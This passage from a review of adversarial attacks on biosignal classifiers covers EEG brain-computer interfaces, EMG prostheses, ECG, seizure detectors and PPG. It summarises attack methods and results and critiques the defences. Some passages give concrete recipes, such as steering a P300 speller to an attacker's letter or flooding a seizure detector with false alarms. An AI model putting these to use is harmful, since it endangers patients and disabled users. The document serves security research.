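The attack was tested on three tasks. In the P300 task, eight people watched six images flash in random order, and the decoder classified whether each flash showed the target image. In the error task, 16 people received feedback, and the decoder used their brain responses to classify the feedback as good or bad. In the motor-imagery task, nine people imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue.

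The three networks were EEGNet, the deeper DeepCNN with four convolutional blocks, and ShallowCNN, which has one block designed to pick up power in frequency bands. The perturbation limit ε was 0.1 for the P300 and error tasks and 0.05 for motor imagery. As a control, Zhang and Wu added random noise that changed every value by +ε or −ε. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained on other trials from the same person.

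| Task | Network | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 (2 classes) | EEGNet | 81.7 | 81.6 | 19.5 |
| | DeepCNN | 83.7 | 83.5 | 20.5 |
| | ShallowCNN | 82.4 | 82.6 | 18.7 |
| Error (2 classes) | EEGNet | 77.0 | 76.9 | 23.5 |
| | DeepCNN | 72.2 | 72.3 | 35.4 |
| | ShallowCNN | 70.8 | 70.7 | 31.6 |
| Motor imagery (4 classes) | EEGNet | 67.1 | 65.5 | 15.6 |
| | DeepCNN | 53.2 | 52.5 | 25.9 |
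| | ShallowCNN | 75.2 | 72.1 | 17.1 |

An attack that uses the model's answer as the label can correct the model's mistakes. With only two classes, a successful attack on a wrong answer always corrects it. An attack that reversed every answer EEGNet gave on the P300 task would therefore leave 18.3% correct, the share EEGNet originally got wrong. The measured accuracy was 19.5%, so the attack reversed nearly every answer. In a second test, with people who were absent from the training data, the attack reduced DeepCNN's accuracy on the error task from 67.19% to 32.81%. These two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the attack had reversed every answer. An attacker who knew the true labels could have reduced accuracy further by leaving the model's errors alone.

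BCIs often average several responses to the same stimulus to cancel noise, but averaging gave little protection against attacks. EEGNet classified averages of ten P300 responses with 95.7% accuracy. When Zhang and Wu perturbed each response before averaging, accuracy fell to 24.6%, presumably because the perturbations were in similar directions and did not cancel. When they perturbed the average itself, it fell to 4.3%. Converting the signal to a spectrogram, which shows its frequencies over time, did not help either. The accuracy of a motor-imagery network that takes spectrograms as input fell from 74.2% to 20.4% under attack.

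### One perturbation for every trial

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, pointed out that this attack comes too late for a live signal. The attacker needs the whole trial to compute the gradient, and by then most of the signal has already passed. A jamming module that can hold data back would avoid the problem, since the decoder waits for the complete trial anyway, but it would have to compute a gradient for every trial without causing a noticeable delay.

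A universal perturbation needs no computation during the attack. The attacker prepares one waveform v in advance and adds it to each trial from the first sample. Liu and colleagues find v by total loss minimisation, which resembles ordinary training except that the network's weights stay fixed and v is what changes:

minimise the average of log p(y′ | x + v) over the training trials, subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

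Here p(y′ | x + v) is the probability the model assigns to its original prediction after the perturbation. The method starts from v = 0, takes a gradient step on a small batch of trials, clips v to between −ε and ε, and repeats. After each pass through the data, it measures the success rate on separate trials and keeps the best v so far. For a targeted attack, it maximises the average log-probability of the attacker's chosen class instead.

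The older universal attack, based on DeepFool, goes through the trials one at a time and adds the smallest extra perturbation that fools the model on the current trial. An addition that works on one trial can undo the effect on another. With ε = 0.2, the DeepFool-based attack lowered ShallowCNN's accuracy on the P300 task from 80% to 46%, while total loss minimisation lowered it to 20%. For EEGNet on the same task, the two methods lowered accuracy to almost the same level, 18% and 17%.

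Universal perturbations mostly make the decoder give the same answer for every input. Under attack, EEGNet's P300 accuracy was 17% and its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 50%. One flash in six shows the target image, so a decoder that always answered "target" would get almost exactly these scores. On motor imagery, which has four equally common classes, a constant answer would score 25%, and all three networks fell to 25–26%.

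The more convenient attack is weaker. Zhang and Wu's trial-by-trial attack cut EEGNet's motor-imagery accuracy to 15.6% with a quarter of the perturbation budget. Some of the damage at ε = 0.2 can also be done by random noise, which lowered EEGNet's motor-imagery accuracy from 61% to 47% in tests by Liu and colleagues.

An attacker who wants one particular answer can succeed by making the decoder give that answer every time. In the targeted tests, the decoders assigned 83–100% of all trials to the attacker's chosen class, even for people who were not in the training data. Liu and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair that interprets every command as "forward".

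These figures are for an attacker who controls every channel separately and knows when each trial starts. When Liu and colleagues instead added the same waveform to all channels, EEGNet's P300 accuracy fell only to 47%, and ShallowCNN's motor-imagery accuracy stayed at 74%. ShallowCNN may have learned to subtract channels from one another, which would cancel anything they share. To deal with unknown timing, Liu and colleagues optimised smaller templates at random positions and tested each at 30 positions per trial. All of them had some effect, but those that were shorter or covered fewer channels had less.

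*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, describes an attacker who computes a universal perturbation once and then injects it continuously where the device acquires the signal. Liu and colleagues added their perturbations to trials that had already passed through the filters, so they did not test this attack.

Other attacks change only part of the recording. In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) describe SAGA, an attack by Feng and colleagues that runs PGD only on a few channels and moments selected by an adaptive mask. They report an average accuracy drop of 77.02% from changing 5% of the data. Cong and colleagues also list attacks that alter maps of the brain's electrical activity instead of the raw signal.

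Total loss minimisation must be rerun for every target class and every network. *Generative Perturbation Network for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) replaces this optimisation with a second network that learns to produce perturbations. The same architecture works for untargeted and targeted attacks, and an extended version can produce perturbations for several targets and victim models at once. The paper reports that its universal perturbations outperform earlier ones. Another version makes a separate perturbation for each signal. It is about as effective as earlier methods but much faster, which would reduce the delay that a jamming module causes.

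### Steering a speller to the attacker's letter

A perturbation that gets every flash classified as a "target" would make a P300 speller useless. To make the speller type a chosen word, the attacker has to perturb some flashes and leave the others alone. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* shows how to do this with a fixed template.

The speller displays 36 characters in a 6 × 6 grid. The user looks at one of them while the six rows and six columns light up in random order, each for 100 milliseconds with a 75-millisecond pause between flashes. Only the row and column that contain the user's character evoke a P300. A classifier checks the 600 milliseconds of EEG after each flash for a P300. The speller combines the classifier's outputs over several rounds and types the character where the selected row and column cross. Fifteen rounds take 31.5 seconds.

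The attacker prepares the template from training recordings of the same user:

1. For every flash that did not evoke a P300, compute the direction in which the classifier's probability of "target" rises fastest, and scale it to length one.
2. Add up all these directions.
3. Keep only frequencies of 0.1–15 Hz and the first 350 milliseconds.
4. Scale each channel to an L2 norm of 0.5. At 240 samples per second, this works out at about 0.055 standard deviations per sample.

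While the user types, the attacker adds the template each time the row or column of the character the attacker wants lights up. In one example, the user looks at the 7, in the sixth row and third column. The attacker adds the template after the flashes of the fifth row and second column, and the speller types Z.

More rounds make the speller more reliable, but they also help the attacker, who can add the template again in each round. For one of the two people in the main test, the attacker's success rate rose from 82.5% with five rounds to 95% with fifteen.

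In a speller based on steady-state responses, all 40 characters flicker at the same time, each at its own frequency between 8 and 15.8 Hz, and the user's visual cortex responds at the frequency of the character they are looking at. The speller compares 1.25 seconds of EEG with sine and cosine waves at each candidate frequency and its multiples. It uses canonical correlation analysis to find the mixture of channels that best matches the waves for each frequency, then types the character whose frequency gives the highest correlation.

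The researchers attacked this speller by looking for a template that raises the correlation with the attacker's frequency. The squared correlation is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix S. This eigenvalue's gradient is hard to compute, so they instead maximised the trace of S, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is never smaller than the average eigenvalue, so increasing the trace raises a lower limit on the correlation. They kept the template within 7–90 Hz so that the speller's filter would not remove it, and aimed for a strength 25 decibels below the EEG, or about 5.6% of its amplitude.

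The resulting template looks like a faint wave at the attacker's frequency, but it causes far more errors than a sine wave of the same strength at a randomly chosen flicker frequency. In one person, the sine wave lowered the share of correctly typed characters from 80% to 48%, while the templates lowered it to 3%. About that share would be correct even if the attack always worked, because the attacker's character is sometimes the one the user wanted.

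| Speller and users | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Attacker's character typed | Range between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, 2 people, 15 rounds | 92% | 4% | 93% | 91–95% |
| P300, 8 people with ALS, 10 rounds | 96% | 30% | 55% | 3–100% |
| Steady-state, 8 people | 87% | 22% | 80% | 17–100% |

The averages for the two groups of eight leave out large differences between users. The eight users with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively paralyses the body, are among the people who need spellers most. For four of them, the attack left at most 10% of characters correct, but for another, 98% were still correct. The paper does not explain why the attack works less well on some people. The abstract's claim that an attacker can spell "anything" holds for some users but not for others. The eight steady-state users were those who performed best without the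 attack out of 35, so they do not represent typical users.

The attacked decoders used conventional machine learning rather than neural networks. The P300 classifier combined spatial filters, a geometric representation of how the channels vary together, and logistic regression. This combination had won a public BCI competition in 2015. The researchers rewrote the classifier in software that computes gradients automatically, and the attack then worked as it would on a neural network. Using a conventional decoder therefore does not by itself protect against these attacks.

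The P300 attack still depends on exact timing. Its success dropped rapidly when the researchers delayed the template relative to the flash, because an unsynchronised template acts like random noise. The steady-state template worked fairly well despite delays, probably because a periodic wave has the same frequency wherever it starts.

### Filtering the signal instead of adding to it

An attacker can avoid the timing problem by changing how the channels mix. EEG software routinely applies spatial filters, which replace each channel with a weighted sum of all the channels. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) train a harmful filter of this kind in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

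For C channels, the filter is a C × C matrix W, and the decoder receives Wx instead of the signal x. The identity matrix would leave the signal unchanged, so the attacker looks for a matrix close to it. Suppose three electrodes read 10, −4 and 6 µV, and the first row of W is 1, 0.02 and −0.03. The first channel then becomes 10 − 0.08 − 0.18 = 9.74 µV.

The attacker finds W by gradient descent on

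minimise −L(θ, Wx, y) + α · (mean squared difference between Wx and x)

averaged over the training trials. The first term rewards misclassification and the second penalises distortion. A large α gives a weak, inconspicuous filter. The attack therefore searches for the largest α at which the decoder does no better than guessing on separate validation trials.

The perturbation is (W − I)x, so it changes with the signal x. Each output sample depends only on the voltages at that instant, so the attacker does not need to know when a trial starts or wait for it to end. For 22 channels, the filter has only 484 entries, while a universal perturbation for the two-second trials that Liu and colleagues used has 5,632.

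Meng and colleagues tested the filters on the same three tasks as Zhang and Wu. These are EEGNet's balanced accuracies when the training and test trials came from the same people:

| Task | Clean | Random filter | Adversarial filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 74.0% | 73.0% | 50.1% |
| Motor imagery | 66.5% | 66.1% | 25.2% |
| P300 | 80.7% | 80.6% | 48.3% |

The search is designed to reduce accuracy to chance level, so the near-chance results do not show how much damage a stronger filter could do. The accuracy of a conventional motor-imagery decoder, which uses spatial filters and logistic regression, fell from 60.0% to 25.0%. A random filter reduced it to 52.5%, a larger loss than random filters caused in any of the networks.

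This attack is hard to compare with the others because it has no fixed perturbation budget. The penalty discourages distortion, but the filter can distort the signal as much as it needs to reduce the decoder's accuracy to chance. Meng and colleagues judge from plots that the changes are barely visible, but they did not run a viewing test like the one Han and colleagues gave two clinicians for ECG. They also present the filter as easier to use than a jamming module, but an attacker would still have to get into the signal-processing software to replace its filter. An attacker who also had access to the training data could use the filter as a backdoor trigger.

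### Seizures, sleep and fatigue

Some EEG models monitor a person instead of carrying out commands. Meng and colleagues write that their earlier attack could arbitrarily change a model's estimate of a driver's fatigue or reaction time. Such a model outputs a number, so the attacker raises or lowers it instead of changing a predicted class.

Early clinical work used adversarial examples mainly to improve models. According to Wu and colleagues, Hussein and colleagues attacked their own seizure classifier and added the resulting examples to its training data, because recordings from before seizures were scarce. This improved accuracy and robustness on two public datasets. *REST* (2020) used adversarial training on networks that classify sleep stages. Its example of the problem is a noisy recording of REM sleep that an ordinary network classifies as wakefulness. The noise does not come from an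 attacker, so the example is little evidence of how easily someone could falsify a sleep report.

The most detailed figures for seizure detection come from Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*. They attacked SeizureTransformer, a recent detector that estimates the probability of a seizure at every time step, on a large public collection of hospital EEGs. An attacker can try either to hide seizures or to cause false alarms. The paper calls these modes "decrease" and "increase", but it reports far more alarms in the "decrease" mode than in the "increase" mode. The labels are probably swapped, so the table classifies the attacks by their effect.

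| Condition | Seizures detected | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57% | 16.7 |
| PGD, causing alarms | 98–100% | 247–286 |
| FGSM, causing alarms | 95–100% | 241–254 |
| PGD, hiding seizures | 39–49% | 8.7–21.6 |
| FGSM, hiding seizures | 54–71% | 23.5–192 |

The ranges cover budgets from 0.01 to 1.0, in the units of the detector's normalised input. Even the smallest budget caused more than 240 false alarms a day, or about one every six minutes, compared with about one every 86 minutes without an attack. The higher detection rate is no benefit, because only about a fifth of the alarms were correct. Staff would probably stop responding to such frequent alarms.

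Hiding seizures was harder. At best, PGD reduced detection from 57% to 39%, and FGSM sometimes increased it, perhaps because its single large step overshot. But PGD took only ten steps of 0.01 from the original recording, so it could not change any value by more than 0.1, even when the budget allowed 1.0. More steps might hide more seizures.

Ordinary faults can do as much damage as the attacks. White noise as strong as the EEG reduced detection to 36%. When Mohammadi and Zarei set the two electrodes at the back of the head to zero, or the two over the temples, the detector found no seizures. They warn that such results may reflect a detector's strict requirements for electrode layout. Even so, an attacker may not need gradients to make this detector miss seizures.

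### Motor-imagery decoders under PGD in 2026

Tests that use only FGSM can overstate robustness. In June 2026, Chowdhury and Hossain reported that their small network, which reads EEG spectrograms, was far more robust than EEGNet. The small network's accuracy rose from 88.21% on clean data to 100% under FGSM at ε = 0.1, so the attack had not found the worst perturbation. If the network was trained on FGSM examples, it may have learned to read the correct class from the perturbation, since FGSM computes each perturbation from the true label. Another column in the same results lists 73.02% accuracy after an FGSM attack, but the paper does not explain how the two tests differ. Chowdhury and Hossain describe PGD as part of their method but report no results for it, so their claim of robustness has little support.

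In September 2026, Rehman and Shafique used PGD on the same public motor-imagery dataset that Zhang and Wu had attacked seven years earlier. They trained EEGNet and ShallowConvNet (which Zhang and Wu call ShallowCNN) on one recording session from each of the nine people and tested them on another. They averaged each accuracy over three training runs.

| Network | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.005 | Share of correct answers lost |
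|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 57.39% | 22.83% | 60% |
| ShallowConvNet | 57.73% | 42.39% | 27% |

EEGNet's accuracy dropped under a perturbation limit only a tenth of the one Zhang and Wu had used for motor imagery. The two results are not exactly comparable, because the 2026 trials are longer and give the attacker about four times as many values to change. Compressed versions of both networks with similar accuracy on unaltered signals were about equally vulnerable.

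ShallowConvNet retained nearly three quarters of its accuracy under attack, more than EEGNet did, although their clean accuracies were almost the same. Clean accuracy therefore does not predict how a decoder will perform under attack. ShallowConvNet's advantage may exist only for very small perturbations, since in 2019 its accuracy fell from 75.2% to 17.1% at ε = 0.05, almost as low as EEGNet's.

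## Are EMG gesture classifiers as easy to fool?

They probably are, at least for an attacker who can edit the digitised signal, but very few studies have tested this. In the clearest result, one fixed perturbation cut a gesture classifier's accuracy from above 90% to below 20%, a drop comparable to those seen in EEG decoders.

### From muscle to gesture

Most of the muscles that bend and straighten the fingers lie in the forearm. A person who has lost a hand can often still contract them, and electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical activity. This activity comes from motor units, each made up of a nerve cell and the muscle fibres it controls. The fibres in a unit fire together, producing a pulse of about 0.5 mV that lasts 8–14 milliseconds, according to *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks*. A stronger contraction recruits more units and makes them fire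 faster. Each electrode records the sum of the overlapping pulses, which looks like noise that grows with effort.

Different gestures use different muscles, so much of the information lies in which electrodes pick up activity. The Myo armband, a consumer device, has eight electrodes around the forearm and takes 200 samples per second from each. EMGNet, a small convolutional network (not the EEG decoder EEGNet), classifies 52 samples at a time, about a quarter of a second. A wavelet transform first turns each channel into a map of its frequencies over time, so the network receives 8 × 15 × 25 = 3,000 numbers, although the armband supplied only 8 × 52 = 416. Most sets of 3,000 numbers don't correspond to any possible recording, so an attack on the transformed data can make the classifier look easier to fool than it would be by changing the signal itself.

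High-density systems replace the band with a grid of closely spaced electrodes. Lin, Wang and Dai (2024) explain in *Robust gesture recognition based on attention-deep fast convolutional neural network* that the grid captures more information. At any instant, its voltages form a small image with one pixel per electrode. A convolutional network can recognise a gesture from a single such image.

For a network that reads single instants, a universal perturbation is one number per electrode, added at every instant. The attacker therefore does not need to know when the gesture starts. Not knowing the timing was a serious problem in the EEG attacks. But this perturbation is a constant voltage, which has a frequency of zero, and EMG pipelines usually filter out everything below about 20 Hz, so the attacker would have to add it after the filter.

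In a prosthetic hand, the recognised gesture becomes a motor command. If the network misclassifies "close" as "open", the hand may drop a cup, and the opposite mistake may stop the user from letting go of something hot. A single wrong decision may cause only a twitch, because the controller decides again several times a second, but a perturbation that is always present could keep the hand doing the wrong thing.

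Current prosthetic hands limit both how much EMG control can help users and how much harm an attack could do. Commercial hands offered natural control of only a few movements when Li, Shi and Yu reviewed them in *Gesture Recognition Using Surface Electromyography and Deep Learning for Prostheses Hand* (2021). More capable hands will probably rely more on neural networks. *Pre-training, personalization, and self-calibration* describes a significant recent shift towards these networks in myoelectric control, the use of EMG to operate a device.

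### The white-box and universal attacks

Xue, Wu and colleagues appear to have made the first adversarial attack on an EMG gesture network, in *White-box attacks on the CNN-based myoelectric control system*. They presented it at a Chinese artificial intelligence conference in June 2021, two years after the first attacks on ECG and EEG classifiers. The attacker had full access to a convolutional network, as in most of the early EEG work.

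A year later, most of the same researchers turned to universal perturbations. In *Detecting the universal adversarial perturbations on high-density sEMG signals* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a single precomputed perturbation reduced a convolutional classifier's accuracy from above 90% to below 20%. Fixed perturbations are well suited to attacking prostheses, as they are to attacking brain-computer interfaces, because they are ready before the signal arrives.

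An accuracy below 20% may mean that the classifier gives the same answer almost every time, as EEGNet did under universal perturbations. With eight equally common gestures, a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right 12.5% of the time. The user might notice a hand stuck in one gesture more easily than one that moves at random.

The drop does not show whether EMG is easier or harder to attack than EEG, because the tests used different perturbation budgets and numbers of classes. A classifier that starts above 90% accuracy can also fall further than a motor-imagery decoder that starts at 67%.

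However, an EMG attacker may find the perturbation easier to hide. A small square wave stands out on an ECG because a heartbeat has a familiar shape. EMG already looks like noise, so fast jitter would be harder to see, and nobody normally watches the EMG trace from a prosthesis. There appears to be no published test of whether people can spot adversarial perturbations in EMG.

### A detector that compares neighbouring electrodes

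The second paper's main proposal is a detector. Neighbouring electrodes on a grid sit above much the same muscle fibres, so their signals normally resemble each other. A perturbation that treats every channel separately can disturb this resemblance. The detector measures it with a feature based on the Chebyshev distance between adjacent channels, which is the largest gap between them:

d(a, b) = the largest |xₐ(t) − x_b(t)| over the time steps t

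The L-infinity distance between two neighbouring channels is the largest difference between them at any moment. Suppose this distance never exceeds 0.02 mV before an attack. If the attacker raises one channel by 0.05 mV and lowers the other by the same amount at the moment of the largest gap, the distance can grow to 0.12 mV. Comparing the channels then reveals an increase of 0.10 mV, twice the change made to either one.

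Xue and colleagues detected more than 90% of the attacks on each of two high-density datasets. The abstract mentions no test against an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could add the same waveform to neighbouring channels. The waveform would cancel when the detector subtracts one channel from the other, so the distance would not change.

This restriction would weaken the attack, but it might still work, since the single waveform that Liu and colleagues added to all EEG channels was effective in some tests. An attacker could also allow small differences between neighbours and penalise large ones during the optimisation. Until someone tests such an adaptive attack on EMG, the detection rate applies only to attackers who ignore the detector.

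False alarms matter too, because a prosthesis makes many decisions. At ten decisions a second, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of normal signals would raise 360 false alarms an hour. If the hand froze each time, the user might switch the detector off.

### EMG attacks since 2022

EMG can also identify people. *Multi-day dataset of forearm and wrist electromyogram for hand gesture recognition* notes that a user can choose a secret gesture as a passcode, so a login depends on both the person's muscles and the gesture. In *Synthetic EMG Based on Adversarial Style Transfer*, Kang, Jiang and Shull (2023) attacked similar identification models with forged signals.

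The attacker has a few leaked fragments of the victim's EMG. Replaying them would look suspicious, since no two natural EMG segments are identical. The attacker therefore uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them, to learn the victim's personal style and apply it to signals with different content. In tests with 18 people and three deep classifiers, the forged signals confused the identification models 99.41% of the time and manipulated their answers 91.51% of the time.

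This attack generates a new recording instead of adding a small perturbation to a genuine one, and no perturbation budget limits it. The result shows that deep EMG classifiers can accept synthetic signals, but it gives little evidence of how small a change would fool a gesture network.

Recent EMG work has mostly moved away from editing the stored signal. The main attack of 2025 used radio waves to reduce the accuracy of a Myo armband's classifier, and *Frequency Interception and Manipulation Vulnerabilities in Myoelectric-Computer Interface Signal Transmission* (Szczesniak, 2025) examined the armband's communication link. *EMG-Based Automatic Gesture Recognition Using Lipschitz-Regularized Neural Networks* describes a defence that limits how strongly a network can react to a perturbation. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published adversarial attack on a wrist-worn EMG interface,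 although Meta has sold an EMG wristband with its display glasses since 2025.

Accuracy can also fall without an attacker. Lin and colleagues designed their network to cope with an electrode grid that shifts on the arm or has damaged electrodes. In July 2026, *Dual-Stream SPP-CNN for High-Precision sEMG Gesture Recognition in Human–Machine Interfaces* still described substantial losses of accuracy under non-ideal conditions. An attack test should therefore include ordinary electrode shifts as a comparison, as the EEG tests did with random noise. A user whose prosthetic hand malfunctions is likely to blame the electrodes first, which could help an attacker go unnoticed.

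### Optical pulse signals

Smartwatches usually measure the pulse by shining a small light into the skin. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the amount reflected varies with each heartbeat. The recording is called a photoplethysmogram (PPG). *PPG-Distill* (2025) describes models that use it to estimate heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood glucose, and Wu and colleagues add the detection of atrial fibrillation to these uses.

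PPG also has foundation encoders. Apple trained one on data from more than 140,000 watch users but has not released it. PaPaGei was trained on 57,000 hours of clinical recordings, and its weights are public, so an attacker could compute gradients through it, as Chowdhury and Hossain, among others, did with EEG networks. But there appears to be no published gradient attack on a model that uses PPG from a sensor on the skin.

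The nearest evidence comes from networks that recover the pulse from video, using the very slight changes in the face's colour caused by blood flow. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) attacked one such network, RPNet, on videos of 11 people.

RPNet outputs a pulse wave instead of a class, so the attacker chooses a false wave to replace it. Speth and colleagues used sine waves with rates from 20 to 240 beats per minute. Their attack takes 50 small steps and, unlike PGD, carries over part of the previous direction as momentum:

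gₖ₊₁ = 0.9 · gₖ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (1/50) · sign(gₖ₊₁)

Here L measures the distance from the false wave, so the attack lowers it. Dividing by ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, keeps any one step from dominating the momentum. After 50 steps, no colour value has changed by more than 1 on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

The budget is tiny, but the attacker can change about 1.66 million values, because each 1.5-second clip has 135 frames of 64 × 64 pixels in three colours. An EMGNet window, by comparison, has 416 samples. To get closer to what a lamp could do, Speth and colleagues also averaged the gradient over each frame, which gives every pixel in the frame the same colour shift and leaves only 405 values to choose. In a further version, the perturbation could only add light.

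They count an attack as successful at a given moment if the predicted heart rate is closer to the false rate than to the true one. With a true rate of 70 beats per minute and a false rate of 180, any prediction above 125 counts. This definition is generous, but an error of 55 beats per minute would already be serious for a patient.

The other pulse attacks forge a signal to pass an identity check. An attacker once needed a recording of the victim's PPG, but *Hiding Your Signals* (2022) warns that video of the face can now be used instead. In *Video is All You Need* (2022), an identity check accepted 14% of signals from other people and 25% of signals recovered from video of the resting victim. If a device allowed three attempts and each had an independent 25% chance, the attacker would get in 58% of the time. Attempts with similar signals would probably succeed or fail together, so the true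 figure would be lower.

### How much evidence exists for each signal

The imbalance is visible in Wu and colleagues' review, which lists 16 attack studies on physiological signals. The table sorts 15 of them by main biosignal, and the other attacked a health-monitoring system that combined ten vital signs. The review also gives the number of publications with each signal's name in the title, as of December 2021.

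| Signal | Publications | Attack studies |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 155,000 | 9 |
| ECG | 104,000 | 5 |
| EMG | 44,900 | 0 |
| PPG | 5,390 | 1 |

These studies include forgeries and attacks on training data as well as adversarial perturbations. The review leaves out the white-box attack that Xue and colleagues had presented that June, but one more study would not narrow the gap much. EMG is a smaller field than EEG or ECG, but this explains only part of the gap. If researchers had attacked EMG as often as the other two signals, relative to its number of publications, the table would show two or three EMG studies. Wu and colleagues suggested that EMG was important and complex enough to attract attacks.

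Few studies have attacked EMG networks. Four attacks are easy to identify: two by Xue and colleagues, the forged identities and the radio attack. The two by Xue and colleagues add a digital perturbation to a gesture recording, and their papers share five authors. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* also cites digital attacks by other groups, including universal perturbations for high-density EMG and FGSM attacks that reduced accuracy from near 100% to near 0%. Those papers are hard to trace, so it is unclear whether an independent group has confirmed the result of Xue and colleagues.

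The EMG attacks have also been tested on little data. The universal attack was tested on two datasets, the identity attack on 18 people, and the radio attack on one dataset with an unstated number of people. For comparison, Zhang and Wu's first EEG paper covered three tasks and 33 participants. For ECG, Han and colleagues used a test set of about 850 recordings, and *SCAR* used three public datasets.

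Still, EMG networks are probably vulnerable too. They are often convolutional networks like the ones that fail on ECG and EEG, and the attacks need only a gradient, regardless of which organ produces the signal. It is unknown how large the perturbation must be for different people and electrode layouts, or whether a person wearing a prosthesis could compensate by contracting their muscles differently.

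## Can a model be fooled by someone who cannot see inside it?

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can still fool it, though this usually takes more work and does less damage than an attack that uses the model's gradients. The attacker can send the model many inputs and learn from its answers, or build adversarial examples on another model and hope that they transfer. These black-box attacks show how much protection a manufacturer gains by keeping a model secret.

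### Learning from the model's answers

Some services return a probability for each class, so an attacker can change the input slightly and watch the probabilities move. Others return only the final class, which is enough for HopSkipJumpAttack, a method from image recognition. Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, applied it to an ECG network:

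1. Take the original ECG and a second ECG that the model puts in a different class.
2. Blend the two, and find the blend at which the model's answer changes by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten queries locate this point to within 0.1% of the distance between the two ECGs.
3. Add about 100 small random perturbations to this blend, one at a time, and note which of them produce the wrong answer. A weighted sum of the perturbations estimates the gradient.
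4. Take a step in the estimated direction, then blend back towards the original ECG. Repeat until the queries run out.

The attacker starts with a second ECG that the model already misclassifies, and uses queries to the model to make it look like the original. Nemoto and colleagues rebuilt a well-known arrhythmia network, which reached about 91% accuracy on the PhysioNet recordings, and measured how close to the original the attack came with different query limits.

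| Query limit | ECGs attacked | Median L2 distance | Smallest L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 97 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

The distances between the adversarial examples and the originals have no stated unit. Nemoto and colleagues judged from plots that the closest examples, all at distances below 10, were practically indistinguishable from the originals. After 15,000 queries, the median example was still about twice that far from its original. The researchers thought a reader might dismiss its perturbation as noise, but no cardiologist checked this.

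The number of queries matters less to an attacker who can upload files than to one who must play signals into a device. At 30 seconds per recording, 15,000 queries would take 125 hours. Nemoto and colleagues suggest limiting how often each patient can use a model, but they point out that an attacker could open several accounts and that strict limits would also keep out patients who need a diagnosis.

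For EEG, *SAFE* (2026) describes tests of two newer query attacks on EEGNet decoders for motor imagery and P300-type responses. The Square attack uses the model's scores and changes randomly placed blocks of the input. The RayS attack needs only the final class and searches among perturbations that move every value up or down by the same amount. Undefended decoders lost less accuracy under these two attacks than under white-box attacks, even though the query attacks were allowed perturbations of up to 0.1 standard deviations and the white-box attacks only up to 0.05.

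### Training a copy of the model

An attacker can also use the queries to train a substitute model and then attack the substitute with ordinary gradient methods. Zhang and Wu did this for EEG in 2019. Later that year, *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jiang, Zhang and Wu) reduced the number of queries by choosing them more carefully.

The attacker starts with EEG from one or two people and has the target model label it. The most informative new queries lie near the boundary between two classes, where the target's label is least predictable. To find them, the attacker takes two recordings with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them. This search runs on the attacker's substitute model, so it uses no queries to the target. The attacker then moves along the boundary to spread out the queries, and has the target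 label the resulting signal. The signal need not look like real EEG, because the target will label any input.

Against EEGNet on the P300 task, this method needed about 3,000 queries to do as much damage as the earlier method did with 6,200. The table gives the target's accuracy in percent after 400 queries.

| Target and task | No attack | EEGNet substitute | DeepCNN substitute | ShallowCNN substitute |
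|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, P300 | 73.8 | 54.9 | 41.4 | 72.7 |
| EEGNet, motor imagery | 54.9 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 40.3 |
| ShallowCNN, error | 71.9 | 70.7 | 69.8 | 44.8 |

An attack's success depends heavily on which substitute model the attacker uses. On the P300 task, adversarial examples from DeepCNN reduced EEGNet's balanced accuracy to about 51%, almost chance level, while those from ShallowCNN lowered it hardly more than random noise did. On the error task, ShallowCNN resisted adversarial examples from both other models but not those from a substitute with its own architecture. An attacker who does not know the architecture may therefore have to try several substitutes. Keeping the architecture secret helps a little, but many EEG products probably use one of a few published designs.

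### Passing an identity check with someone else's EEG

Some systems use EEG as a password, on the theory that each person's brain activity has a recognisable pattern, or "brainprint". *Time-Frequency Jointed Imperceptible Adversarial Attack to Brainprint Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2024) covers white-box and grey-box attacks on deep networks for this task. In September 2026, Tapal and Bagley studied an attacker with much less access, who has a stolen EEG recording, submits altered versions of it under another person's name and learns only whether the system accepts them.

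The identity checks in the study are simpler than deep networks. They measure how strongly each pair of electrodes varies together, take the logarithm of the resulting matrix and compare it with the enrolled user's average. The attacker can alter a recording in eight ways, including adding noise, mixing in another recording or adding part of one channel to another. A program makes 1,000 attempts per recording session, increasingly favouring the alterations that gain acceptance with little distortion.

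Tapal and Bagley used six public datasets, two for each type of recording. The thresholds in the table are set to reject about 10% of the real user's recordings.

| What the person was doing | Unaltered impostor recordings accepted | Altered recordings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | 81–90% | 76–86% |
| Watching rapid visual stimuli | 10–11% | 14–16% |
| Imagining hand movements | 0–7% | 0–5% |

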